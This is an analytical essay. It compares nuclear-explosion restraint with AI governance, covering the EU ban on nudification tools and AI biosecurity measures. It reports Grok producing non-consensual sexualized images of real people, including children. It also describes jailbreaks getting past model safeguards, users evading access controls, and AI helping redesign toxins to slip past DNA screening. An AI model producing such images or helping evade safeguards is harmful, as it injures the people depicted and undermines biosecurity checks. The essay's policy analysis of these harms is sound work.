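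The two gas industries didn't need the cavities equally. According to Pell, the Appalachian states already had 38.6 percent of American gas storage, so Columbia Gas could look for ordinary sites. The Soviet gas plants had to store a corrosive liquid that would otherwise have required expensive tanks. The Soviet coal, fertilizer and oil-refining industries tried nuclear explosions once or twice and lost interest, even though the people living near their sites had no more say than those living near other sites. Contained uses spread only in the Soviet Union, where the public could not object and the ministries didn't need to make a profit, so comparing the two countries can't separate the effects of those two conditions.

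### Did economics end one program and a moratorium the other?

The treaty did more than anything else to stop the canal, the project Plowshare's planners had wanted most. Economics and public refusal ended the remaining American work, which was on gas. A common short account says that economics and public refusal ended the American program and a test moratorium ended the Soviet one, but this leaves out the canal.

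The evidence is fairly clear that the U.S. gas tests did not recover their costs. Distillations cites a National Science Foundation study that put the cost of the Rulison test at nearly $11 million and the value of its gas at no more than $1.5 million. Based on the U.S. Department of Energy's estimate of what the three gas wells could return, gas prices would have had to be between two and a half and seven times higher to break even.

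Over the next ten years American gas prices did rise by more than that, before allowing for inflation, but nobody came back to the method. Poor economics explains why the companies left in 1973 and 1974 but doesn't fully explain why none returned. One economic reason is that hydraulic fracturing was improving, but Colorado's voters had also given themselves a veto over every explosion. The department adds that Congress was unlikely ever to approve a commercial venture between government and industry without public support. In its final report on the program, which Distillations quotes, the AEC conceded that "the whole concept tends to appall people". By 1975 either the poor economics or the public opposition would probably have been enough to end the program.

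The short version's account of the Soviet program can be checked against the program's history, because Gorbachev stopped the explosions twice. The engineers resumed them after the first moratorium but not after the second. So a moratorium could stop the explosions, but something else must explain why the second moratorium lasted.

By 1989 orders were falling and the public had turned against nuclear projects. Then the Soviet Union broke up, so when the company Chetek asked for an exception to the moratorium in 1992, no powerful ministry supported it. Four years later the test ban treaty made the halt permanent in principle. The moratorium explains why the explosions stopped, but only partly why they did not resume.

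### What the historians emphasize

The publisher's summary of Kaufman's book attributes Plowshare's end to skeptical politicians, pressure to end nuclear testing and a shortage of government money. In his review of the book, the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin draws the main lesson that the test ban hindered Plowshare most, but he also mentions cost overruns, bad forecasts of the tests' effects, and a collapse of public confidence in the AEC by the mid-1970s.

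Scott Kirsch, a geographer whose book *Proving Grounds* covers the earthmoving side of Plowshare, gives more credit to scientists who objected. In *Geography professor writes first in-depth account of scheme* (2005), a university press release, he calls the opposition, especially among environmental scientists, critical to the program's defeat. He also attributes the defeat partly to a challenge to the AEC's belief that it could predict fallout accurately and that the fallout would be harmless. The Sedan and Palanquin shots support his point about prediction, since neither went as the AEC had forecast.

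Nordyke attributes the end of American digging to the close of the canal study and rising public sensitivity to contamination, and the end of the gas work to the wariness of customers and investors. Much of the difference between these accounts comes from their subjects, since a book about craters is likely to emphasize biologists and treaties, while an engineer who knew the gas program is likely to emphasize customers and investors.

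Nordyke and Kirsch disagree about whether the public was right. Nordyke thought the dose from the gas was trivial and that engineers had to accept the public's refusal anyway. Kirsch thought the objectors had caught the AEC claiming to know more than it did. A cleaner explosive would have done more to solve the problem Nordyke saw than the one Kirsch saw, because people still have to believe the agency that forecasts a small release, and by 1970 few people in Utah or Colorado believed the AEC.

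Findlay (1990) calls the whole episode a "fiasco" in the subtitle of *Nuclear dynamite*. That word suits an idea that didn't work rather than a good idea that people decided to do without, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the case as a precedent.

### Was it restraint, or just a bad idea?

On the skeptical view, giving up peaceful nuclear explosions took no restraint because nobody much wanted them, so it isn't evidence of whether people could give up something valuable. Livermore considered 54 possible digging projects in 25 countries, according to Kirsch, and the United States built none of them. Fracturing with water and sand turned out to be the better way to get the gas. The sea-level canal wasn't needed, and nobody has dug it by any method.

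Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, replies to arguments of this kind in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He collects technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, weather warfare, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries considered or began. He argues that hindsight distorts how people read such cases. People forget technologies that nobody built, and when they do remember one, they naturally assume that it would never have worked, that the people in charge knew this, and that they would otherwise have raced for it. That is sometimes true, but Maas finds that in other cases governments held back because of infighting, diplomatic bargaining, public pressure or real worry about the risks.

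The reply is somewhat persuasive here, because the people involved thought they were giving up something that might be useful. The American government spent about $750 million (in 1996 dollars) on Plowshare. In 1970 the canal commissioners still had confidence in nuclear excavation, and in 1974 federal auditors thought that gas released by nuclear explosions might, at best, be cheaper than gas from fracturing.

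The restraint also caused some of the poor value. The treaty delayed the large crater tests that Groves needed before he could recommend nuclear digging, and a technology tends to look unproven and expensive when people are not allowed to test it.

Maas warns against a bad inference, but his warning doesn't show that the explosions were valuable, which has to be judged use by use. For American gas, the hindsight judgment that they had little value seems right, since three tests gave poor results and a competing method did the job better. Nobody knows whether they would have been useful on the Colombian canal route. The Soviet surveys, storage cavities and well closures are the clearest cases of restraint, since they worked, customers had used them, and the government stopped them for the sake of a test ban. But the country could manage without them, so it is fairest to call this real restraint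 that required little sacrifice. That makes it weak evidence about whether governments would give up something they needed more.

Maas lists several features that seem to have helped restraint in the past. The technology took a long time to develop, its payoff was uncertain, and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way. One institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. Maas doesn't offer this list as a plan for AI. He thinks these features are missing or weaker in AI, and that AI also lacks many of the features that have made joint bans on weapons possible.

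Plowshare fits his description closely. One agency ran it for 16 years without a product to sell, and it ended within two years of its last test. The Soviet program had some uses that paid for themselves early, and it lasted until its government gave priority to another goal. Companies sell AI systems at every stage of development, so in this respect AI is at least as far from Plowshare as the Soviet program was, and perhaps much further.

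### Technologies that people wanted and did without

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has looked for cases where restraint meant giving up more. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarizes three that Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated.

| Technology | What people gave up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
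| Cooling the planet by dispersing particles in the upper atmosphere | Benefits of $1 to 10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 to 10 billion | Climate scientists and activists blocked even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives | Bans, and in the United States rules that raised building costs about tenfold |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines | More than a month's head start on vaccination | Medical ethics and the review boards that enforce it |

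The sums are far larger than anything a nuclear-dug canal could have saved. Korzekwa thinks social norms explain much of the restraint, especially where regulators could enforce them. He also notes that planetary cooling faces the same circular problem that hurt the canal. Opponents say nobody has shown it to be safe, but that is because they have stopped the experiments.

Korzekwa himself raises the biggest doubt about these cases. A benefit worth trillions to the world may be worth little to any one company or government that could pursue it. Vaccine makers, for instance, would not obviously have earned more by finishing a month or two earlier. If no one in particular could collect the gain, no one was tempted to pursue it, and the case starts to resemble the Alaskan harbor. Korzekwa expects developers to collect the value of AI more easily than anyone could collect the value of nuclear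 power or planetary cooling.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation could stop AI research for decades while the rest of society carried on much as before. It gives a longer list, which includes biological weapons, human cloning for military purposes and nuclear explosions in construction. It describes the explosions as proposed but not developed, although the Soviet Union did develop them.

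A list like this can show that restraint is possible but not how likely it is, because its compilers looked for technologies that people had stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that the list has 20 cases of restraint. If they came from a total of 25 dangerous and tempting technologies, restraint usually works. If they came from 400, it works one time in twenty. AI Impacts acknowledges part of this problem, saying that most technologies never face a ban, but argues that frightening ones are a different group. That is plausible, but to test it, somebody would have to count the frightening technologies that went ahead.

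The count of successes is also unreliable. Maas thinks it is too low because many abandoned ideas left no public record, but it may be too high because some entries on such lists were never very attractive.

Studying only cases where a technology was restrained also makes it hard to tell why restraint worked. If all of those cases involved public protest, protest will look effective, even if it was just as common where the technology went ahead. Rulison had protesters and lawsuits, and the AEC fired the shot anyway. The main advantage of studying peaceful explosions in detail is that the same technology went ahead in some places and stopped in others, so the record includes protests that failed as well as ones that succeeded.

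### What outsiders can see

Korzekwa points out that building a reactor soon attracts notice, while a data center training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. The same difficulty in telling uses apart made peaceful nuclear explosions awkward for diplomats.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that whether rival governments can agree to limit a technology with both civil and military uses depends on how easily those uses can be told apart and how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look very closely to catch cheating. The more deeply the technology is built in, the more other secrets a close inspection exposes. Agreement is hardest when both problems are present, because any inspection thorough enough to be useful reveals too much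 for governments to accept.

Peaceful explosions had both problems, and negotiators worked on this trade-off from 1958 to 1961. Later treaties avoided it by changing what they regulated, first with a shared yield limit and then with a ban on the explosion itself, which seismometers can detect from another continent.

A rule that outsiders can check usually forbids some harmless things too. The ban on nuclear explosions applies whether the purpose is to close a burning gas well or to test a warhead. Governments accepted this because by then hardly any of them wanted the harmless uses. They might not have accepted it if a large industry had depended on those uses.

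### Four questions for any technology

The nuclear record suggests four questions to ask about a technology that some people want to stop.

1. **Does each use carry a visible harm?** Tritium went wherever the gas went, so every household on the pipeline had a reason to object. A seismic shot left most of its radioactivity deep underground in a remote place, and few people had any reason to think about it.
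2. **Who can refuse it?** Only refusals that actually block something count. Pennsylvania's petitioners could reach the officials who controlled a lease, while the protesters at Rulison had nothing the company needed. Customers, landowners, regulators, voters and foreign governments have all had this power over some project.
3. **What is lost by going without, and who loses it?** The comparison should be with the best alternative that people knew of at the time, as well as the one that won in the end. A loss spread thinly over everyone produces less pressure to continue than a smaller one that falls on a single company or ministry.
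4. **Is there something observable to forbid?** It could be an event, a material or a facility, so long as outsiders can detect it without having to judge anyone's purpose. If the only thing that separates the permitted use from the forbidden one is what the user intends, or what the user learns, a rule will be very hard to check.

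## AI that makes sexual images of real people: a capability banned by law

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person naked or in a sexual scene. Since December 2, 2026, European Union law has banned companies from offering tools that do this without the consent of the person shown.

Making sexual images of real people is a capability line, meaning something AI systems can be built to do that developers can pursue, limit or drop separately from other capabilities. Lawmakers can halt a line by stopping its development or use, or narrow it by restricting who may use it, for what, or how far it goes. Much of the European law narrows this line, because companies may still develop image generators that are technically able to make such images, though people usually call the law a ban.

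### The harm and the Grok scandal

The victims are mostly women and girls, and they are easy to identify because the picture serves the abuser's purpose only if people recognize the face. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that users wanted to control the victim and humiliate her publicly, as well as sexual gratification. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, published by Indicator, cites a survey for UNICEF which estimated that 1.2 million children across 11 countries had been targeted with fake nudes.

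Until recently an abuser had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and post it elsewhere. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, combined these steps. After its maker, xAI, added image editing in December 2025, users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and the result appeared in the same public thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualized images of real people within weeks, including some of children. The European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened investigations.

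Grok was still making sexualized images of real people after the scandal. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about two million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and examined some 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. About 3 percent of these contained a sexualized image of a real person made without consent. About 81 percent of the targets looked feminine, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

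### The European ban

The ban became law as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill the Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The bill simplified some rules and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament used their amendments to add a ban on "nudifier" systems, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached agreement on May 7, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connects the agreement to the outrage over Grok.

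Being part of this bill probably helped the ban pass quickly. Without the bill, the high-risk duties would have started on August 2, so companies that might have objected to the ban had a strong reason to want it adopted as part of the package. The bill entered into force on July 27, and the ban took effect four months later.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A company that offers an AI system breaks the rule in either of two situations:

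- The system is meant to produce such material.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and repeatable result, without significant technical modification, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The second situation includes general-purpose image generators like Grok. A company whose ordinary editing tool reliably undresses people on request can break the law even if it never intended that use. But a company with up-to-date safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output, doesn't break the law just because someone occasionally gets past them.

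The AI Act also forbids using a system to make such images. But its rules for users do not cover people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, so a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate is subject to national criminal law instead.

A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including wholly artificial images, regardless of consent. There are exceptions for police work and for testing whether a system complies. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft. The Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026) gives January 8, 2027, as the end of the consultation on them.

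The ban does not apply to realistic pictures that leave the intimate parts covered, so an app may still put a real woman in a bikini without asking her. Fontana and colleagues used a broader definition of abuse. The most common requests they found were for more revealing clothing or a sexualized outfit, and 42 percent of the abusive conversations involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. Many of the images that people complained about in the January scandal that prompted the ban would therefore still be lawful under it.

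### American and British law

| | European Union | United States (federal) | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law forbids | Offering a system that makes such images, or using one professionally to do so | Knowingly publishing such images, real or fake | Creating or requesting such images, and making or supplying the tools |
| Duties on companies | Adequate safeguards | Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | All reasonable steps to prevent misuse, as a defense |
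| Start | December 2, 2026 | Signed May 2025, platform duties from May 19, 2026 | February 6, 2026, for images and June 29, 2026, for tools |
| Highest penalty | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover | Criminal penalties for publishers, and $53,088 per violation for platforms | Three years in prison for making or supplying a tool |

The American law, the Take It Down Act, regulates what happens to an image after someone makes it. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that it applies to individuals who post the images and to websites and apps that host what users upload. In May 2026 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites, complaining that they gave victims no way to request removal. A site could resolve that complaint by adding a removal request form while keeping its generator running.

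British law goes furthest in targeting the tools themselves. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offense to make, adapt or supply a thing, including a program or service, for use in generating such images. Prosecutors don't have to prove what the maker intended, only that a reasonable person would consider the thing to be for that use. Company directors can be guilty along with their company. For acts committed abroad, the offense applies only to British nationals and organizations, which is a serious gap because the business operates across borders.

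### Evidence of effect

The European ban took effect too recently to show up in any figures, and the British offense of supplying tools is only about five months old. The Home Office's police guidance on the offense, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), dates from October. So most of the evidence concerns earlier laws and pressure on the companies that serve the trade.

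Traffic was steady before the newer laws. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites with over 40 million visitors a month in total. Its figure is probably larger partly because it included face-swapping and editing sites that lacked safeguards. On April 1, 2026, people in Britain could reach 163 of the 181 sites. Creating the images had been an offense there for almost two months, but the offense of supplying the tools had not yet taken effect, so the count serves only as a baseline for judging the newer law.

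The closest thing to a before-and-after test is a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which Fontana and colleagues summarize. It found that a new American regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people make these images. But those forums attract committed users, and the law may have done more to deter casual users.

App stores have acted mostly when pressed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found the apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer turned them up in June. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple then removed several.

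In October the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) described what test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could still download. Both stores blocked the most explicit search terms, but ordinary ones led to 135 apps that could undress people in photographs. This fits with the June result, since the stores had blocked only the most obvious searches. Apple tightened its rules three days after the group asked for comment.

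The 135 apps had earned $3.9 billion, but that sum covers everything people used them for, including ordinary photo editing. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an estimate of just over $36 million for the undressing apps, about a hundredth as much. The smaller sum is closer to what the ban costs companies that obey it and keep their other features.

Sellers also disguise their apps. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that researchers traced a network of more than 400 apps and websites to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong. The network included apps that looked like innocent tools until the user had installed them.

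Payments to these sellers have also been hard to block. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to refuse them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many sites still displayed familiar payment logos but often passed the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes enforcement harder. Advertising has been hard to stop too. Meta promised a crackdown in June 2025, but Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found at least 4,431 of these ads on Meta's platforms from December 4 onward. Some seem to have been scams that delivered no pictures.

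San Francisco sued the operators of 22 nudification services. According to Indicator, the case led to two settlements and the closing of 11 sites in California. David Chiu, the city attorney who brought the case, acknowledged that his powers were limited.

### Models already on people's computers

All these measures work through a company, such as a website, a store or a payment firm. People can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without one. A person who has downloaded an image model can run it at home, and its maker can no longer withdraw that copy or add a filter to it. People can also adapt a general model to depict a particular person using only a few pictures. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a count of almost 35,000 such "deepfake" variants of open image models, most of them sexual.

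The European rule requires a company to correct misuse only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system, and the regulation mentions open-source releases as an example. If users must significantly modify a model before it will make the images, the ban doesn't apply to its original maker. Somebody who offers an adapted version to others can still break the law, and so can a company that releases a model without safeguards. British law also covers the person who makes the adaptation.

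Neither law gives the police a way to detect what happens on a private computer, so they usually learn of an image only once it circulates. Even the app stores have a similar problem. The Tech Transparency Project found that apps kept working on its test phones after the stores had removed them.

The law can still make the images harder to get, because running and adapting a model takes more skill and equipment than opening an app. Many users of a one-dollar service would probably not bother, so the ban could stop many abusers but have little effect on the most determined ones.

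### What the ban costs, and what it proves

The four questions drawn from the nuclear record help explain why lawmakers could agree so easily. The harm is visible and each image has a recognizable victim, whereas Plowshare's gas would have spread a little extra radiation among millions of customers. Many businesses, including stores, payment firms and web hosts, can refuse to take part. The consent rule also gives people a veto over sexual pictures of themselves, much as Colorado's voters won a veto over each nuclear explosion.

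Society loses very little by giving up this capability. The regulation still allows medical imaging, clothing try-on apps, art that isn't realistic, and sexual images made with consent. In the letter that Indicator quotes, internet safety groups wrote that nudifiers serve "no good purpose". One of them, Thorn, added that it seldom asks for a complete ban on a technology.

The forbidden images are also fairly easy to recognize, unlike what weapons designers learned from a peaceful explosion. But they are easier for a person to recognize than for a machine, at least at scale. Fontana and colleagues used a model that initially flagged 2,643 conversations, and only about 1,500 remained after they combined its results with human judgment. Consent isn't visible in a picture, so the regulation requires companies that offer sexual image tools to collect proof of it.

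Lawmakers banned a use with almost no lawful value, and the general capability to edit and generate images remains legal and profitable. The case is therefore better evidence that a ban can require little sacrifice than that bans work. The American gas wells were similar, in that nobody fought very hard to keep them.

This ban is a harder case than the gas wells in one way, because millions of people want the forbidden product. The nuclear programs ended when few customers were left, and only governments could supply the explosives. Here demand continues and some of the tools can no longer be withdrawn, so the ban faces a risk of failure that the nuclear restraints did not. Falling traffic to the sites during 2027 would be good evidence that the ban works, provided users had not moved to disguised apps or their own models.

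The requirement for safeguards is a more useful precedent than the ban on dedicated apps, because it applies to products that companies want to keep selling. Its first serious test will come if the Commission has to decide whether a large company's image generator is safe enough, because fixing the generator could also lose the company lawful business.

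## AI that could help make biological weapons

If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, people outside the project might learn of it only when patients began arriving in hospitals, whereas the victim of a fake nude can recognize it and complain. No attack of this kind is publicly known, so companies and governments have to rely on indirect evidence when deciding what to restrict. The restrictions also limit AI skills that medical researchers want very much.

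### Chat models and design models

General chat models such as Claude and ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary language and might coach someone with little training through laboratory work that normally takes years to learn. Specialized models design proteins, genomes or drug molecules. They take expertise to use well, but they might help an expert design something that does not exist in nature.

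MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* describes how researchers ran a drug-discovery AI in reverse and got a list of 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These were chemicals rather than germs, and turning the list into a weapon would take much more work. The article also reports that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, is more worried because scientists have since used AI to produce novel viruses.

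The two kinds of model are starting to merge. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that this general-purpose model scored 85 percent on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Its predecessor scored 79 percent.

### What the trials found

The best evidence about novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus but used a harmless one, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

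Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent of the others, and they usually got further through each procedure before failing. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any chat model.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect, but only weak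 evidence that AI had no effect.

The trial's result may be too high or too low for today's users. Success was easier because the companies' safety filters were off and participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. One was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon. The trial suggests that Anthropic added those protections before they were needed, as a company would want to do.

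AI helps much more with work done on a computer. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial, which compared an early version of the company's Beam model with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Novices used one or the other to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and graders checked each plan for 14 elements that a workable one would need. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. But the group was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory,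 so the trial adds little to what Hong's team found.

According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute found a similar gap between knowledge and practice. Models were getting better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, warned in October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

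### Where one company draws the line

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people make weapons that already exist. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says a model reaches CB-2 when it could replace the very specialized expertise that a well-resourced team would need. The lower threshold roughly matches the worry about novices and chat models, and the higher one roughly matches the worry about experts and design.

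Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold in July 2026, and did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It has not yet judged that any model has reached the higher threshold. But when it released Mythos 5 in June, it called its conclusion that the model fell short of that threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

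In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Its evidence, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), came partly from an exercise in which people used the model on demanding research problems, including one about viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated how new its ideas were.

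Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each such release, agreed with the decision but complained that outsiders could not tell what score would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would warn of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR, writing about the previous model, objected that the judgment rests mostly on exercises with human participants. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, since Anthropic already adds protections before a model crosses the higher one.

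Anthropic also writes the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a recent update to the one for novel weapons. Like the AEC, it judges the safety of what it promotes. It publishes its tests in more detail than the AEC usually did and has restricted its own products at some cost, but no regulator checks its judgment.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with fairly small language models in *Deep Ignorance*. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats and equally well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted a good deal of further training meant to restore the knowledge. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, and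 a much more capable model might work out some of the missing material.

The developers of Evo 2, a model that designs genomes, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. The model then did poorly on those viruses, as intended. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that further training on such viruses restored part of the ability. Leaving out this data also makes the model less useful for medicine, since a model trained without human viruses is not much use to someone designing a vaccine against one.

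### Filters on answers

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms, which it describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable is for everyone and has filters, while approved organizations get Mythos, which has some of the filters lifted. The filters are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When one detects a forbidden subject, a weaker model answers instead.

These filters are hard but not impossible to beat. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an early version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Between two models released six months apart, however, the time its experts needed to do this for biological questions rose from about ten minutes to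 more than seven hours, which will discourage a casual user but probably not a government.

A filter would mostly block honest biologists because attackers are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a million biology conversations is malicious, and that a filter catches all of those but also wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It would block about 10,000 honest conversations for every malicious one. Cutting the false alarms by 85 percent would still leave about 1,500.

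Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 in June with a filter that blocked almost all biology, to make the model available for everything else. In August the company refined the filter, which then sent biology requests to a weaker model about 85 percent less often. Students and doctors benefited most. Fable still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, which made it unusable for professional biology.

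Even better filters will block some legitimate research, because it can look the same as weapons work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ they want to prevent. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on snake venom. Diplomats had the same problem telling peaceful nuclear explosions from weapons tests.

### Vetted access

A company can also limit who may use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos through a verification program. By default, approved users must let the company keep their data for 30 days so it can check for misuse. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic was building the program with the US government, and biology and chemistry researchers outside the program could use only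 the company's less capable Opus models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers the previous eight months, gives some idea of how well control over users works. It lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harm. All the misuse it describes involved the weaker models, except for one case of distillation, in which somebody used a stronger model's answers to train another model. This suggests that the tighter controls on Fable and Mythos are working, although Anthropic can report only the misuse it caught.

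The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that scientists got around controls meant to keep out users in certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. In May, one wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not name the scientists or their countries, partly because it wasn't sure what they intended.

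Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* goes too far in describing five cases of people using the models to develop biological weapons. Anthropic said they used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the Times that nobody announces such a plan "in a comic book kind of way".

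Vetting works less well against a qualified scientist with a respectable employer than against people with no good reason to ask. The FBI concluded that a researcher at an Army biodefense laboratory, who would have passed almost any check, mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, and many do so voluntarily. Unlike the other measures, this screening controls a physical product, so it works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any.

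Screening of DNA orders currently has gaps. In a 2024 test by researchers at MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA that they should have stopped. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Wittmann and colleagues worked with the software's makers to fix it before publishing, and the improved tools caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the median human expert on a test of evading such screening.

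DNA screening is a small burden on honest researchers, because few of them order anything on the list, and those who do can show why they need it. The main problem is that a supplier who skips the check saves money and may gain customers. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites an open letter from this year asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping. In *Anthropic report*, a commentary from September, the physician Gounder (2026) counts DNA screening among the gaps in American rules and points out that no law required Anthropic to block anyone.

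### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models weaken every measure except DNA screening. Vetting and filters both fail on downloaded copies, as filters already do with image generators. Leaving hazardous data out of training holds up better, because the model never learns the material, but a skilled user can try to train it back in.

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by months. If that continues, the abilities that Anthropic put behind filters in 2026 could be free to download in 2027, unless developers of open models leave the relevant data out of training. Filters and vetting therefore mostly delay access, which is useful if governments spend the extra time improving screening and vaccines.

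Competition makes this worse. Reflection ran its trial to find out how much Beam would add to the help people could already get from Kimi K3. That is a sensible question for one company, but if every company asks only that, each release looks nearly harmless even as the help available for making biological weapons increases.

### Whether to halt or narrow

Judged by the four questions drawn from the nuclear record, the harm here does little to prompt action. After a cratering explosion, a biologist in Alaska or an instrument in Japan could measure the fallout, and people could argue about a number. The closest equivalent for biological AI is a trial like Hong's, which took eight weeks of laboratory work. Newer models were already on sale when the results came out.

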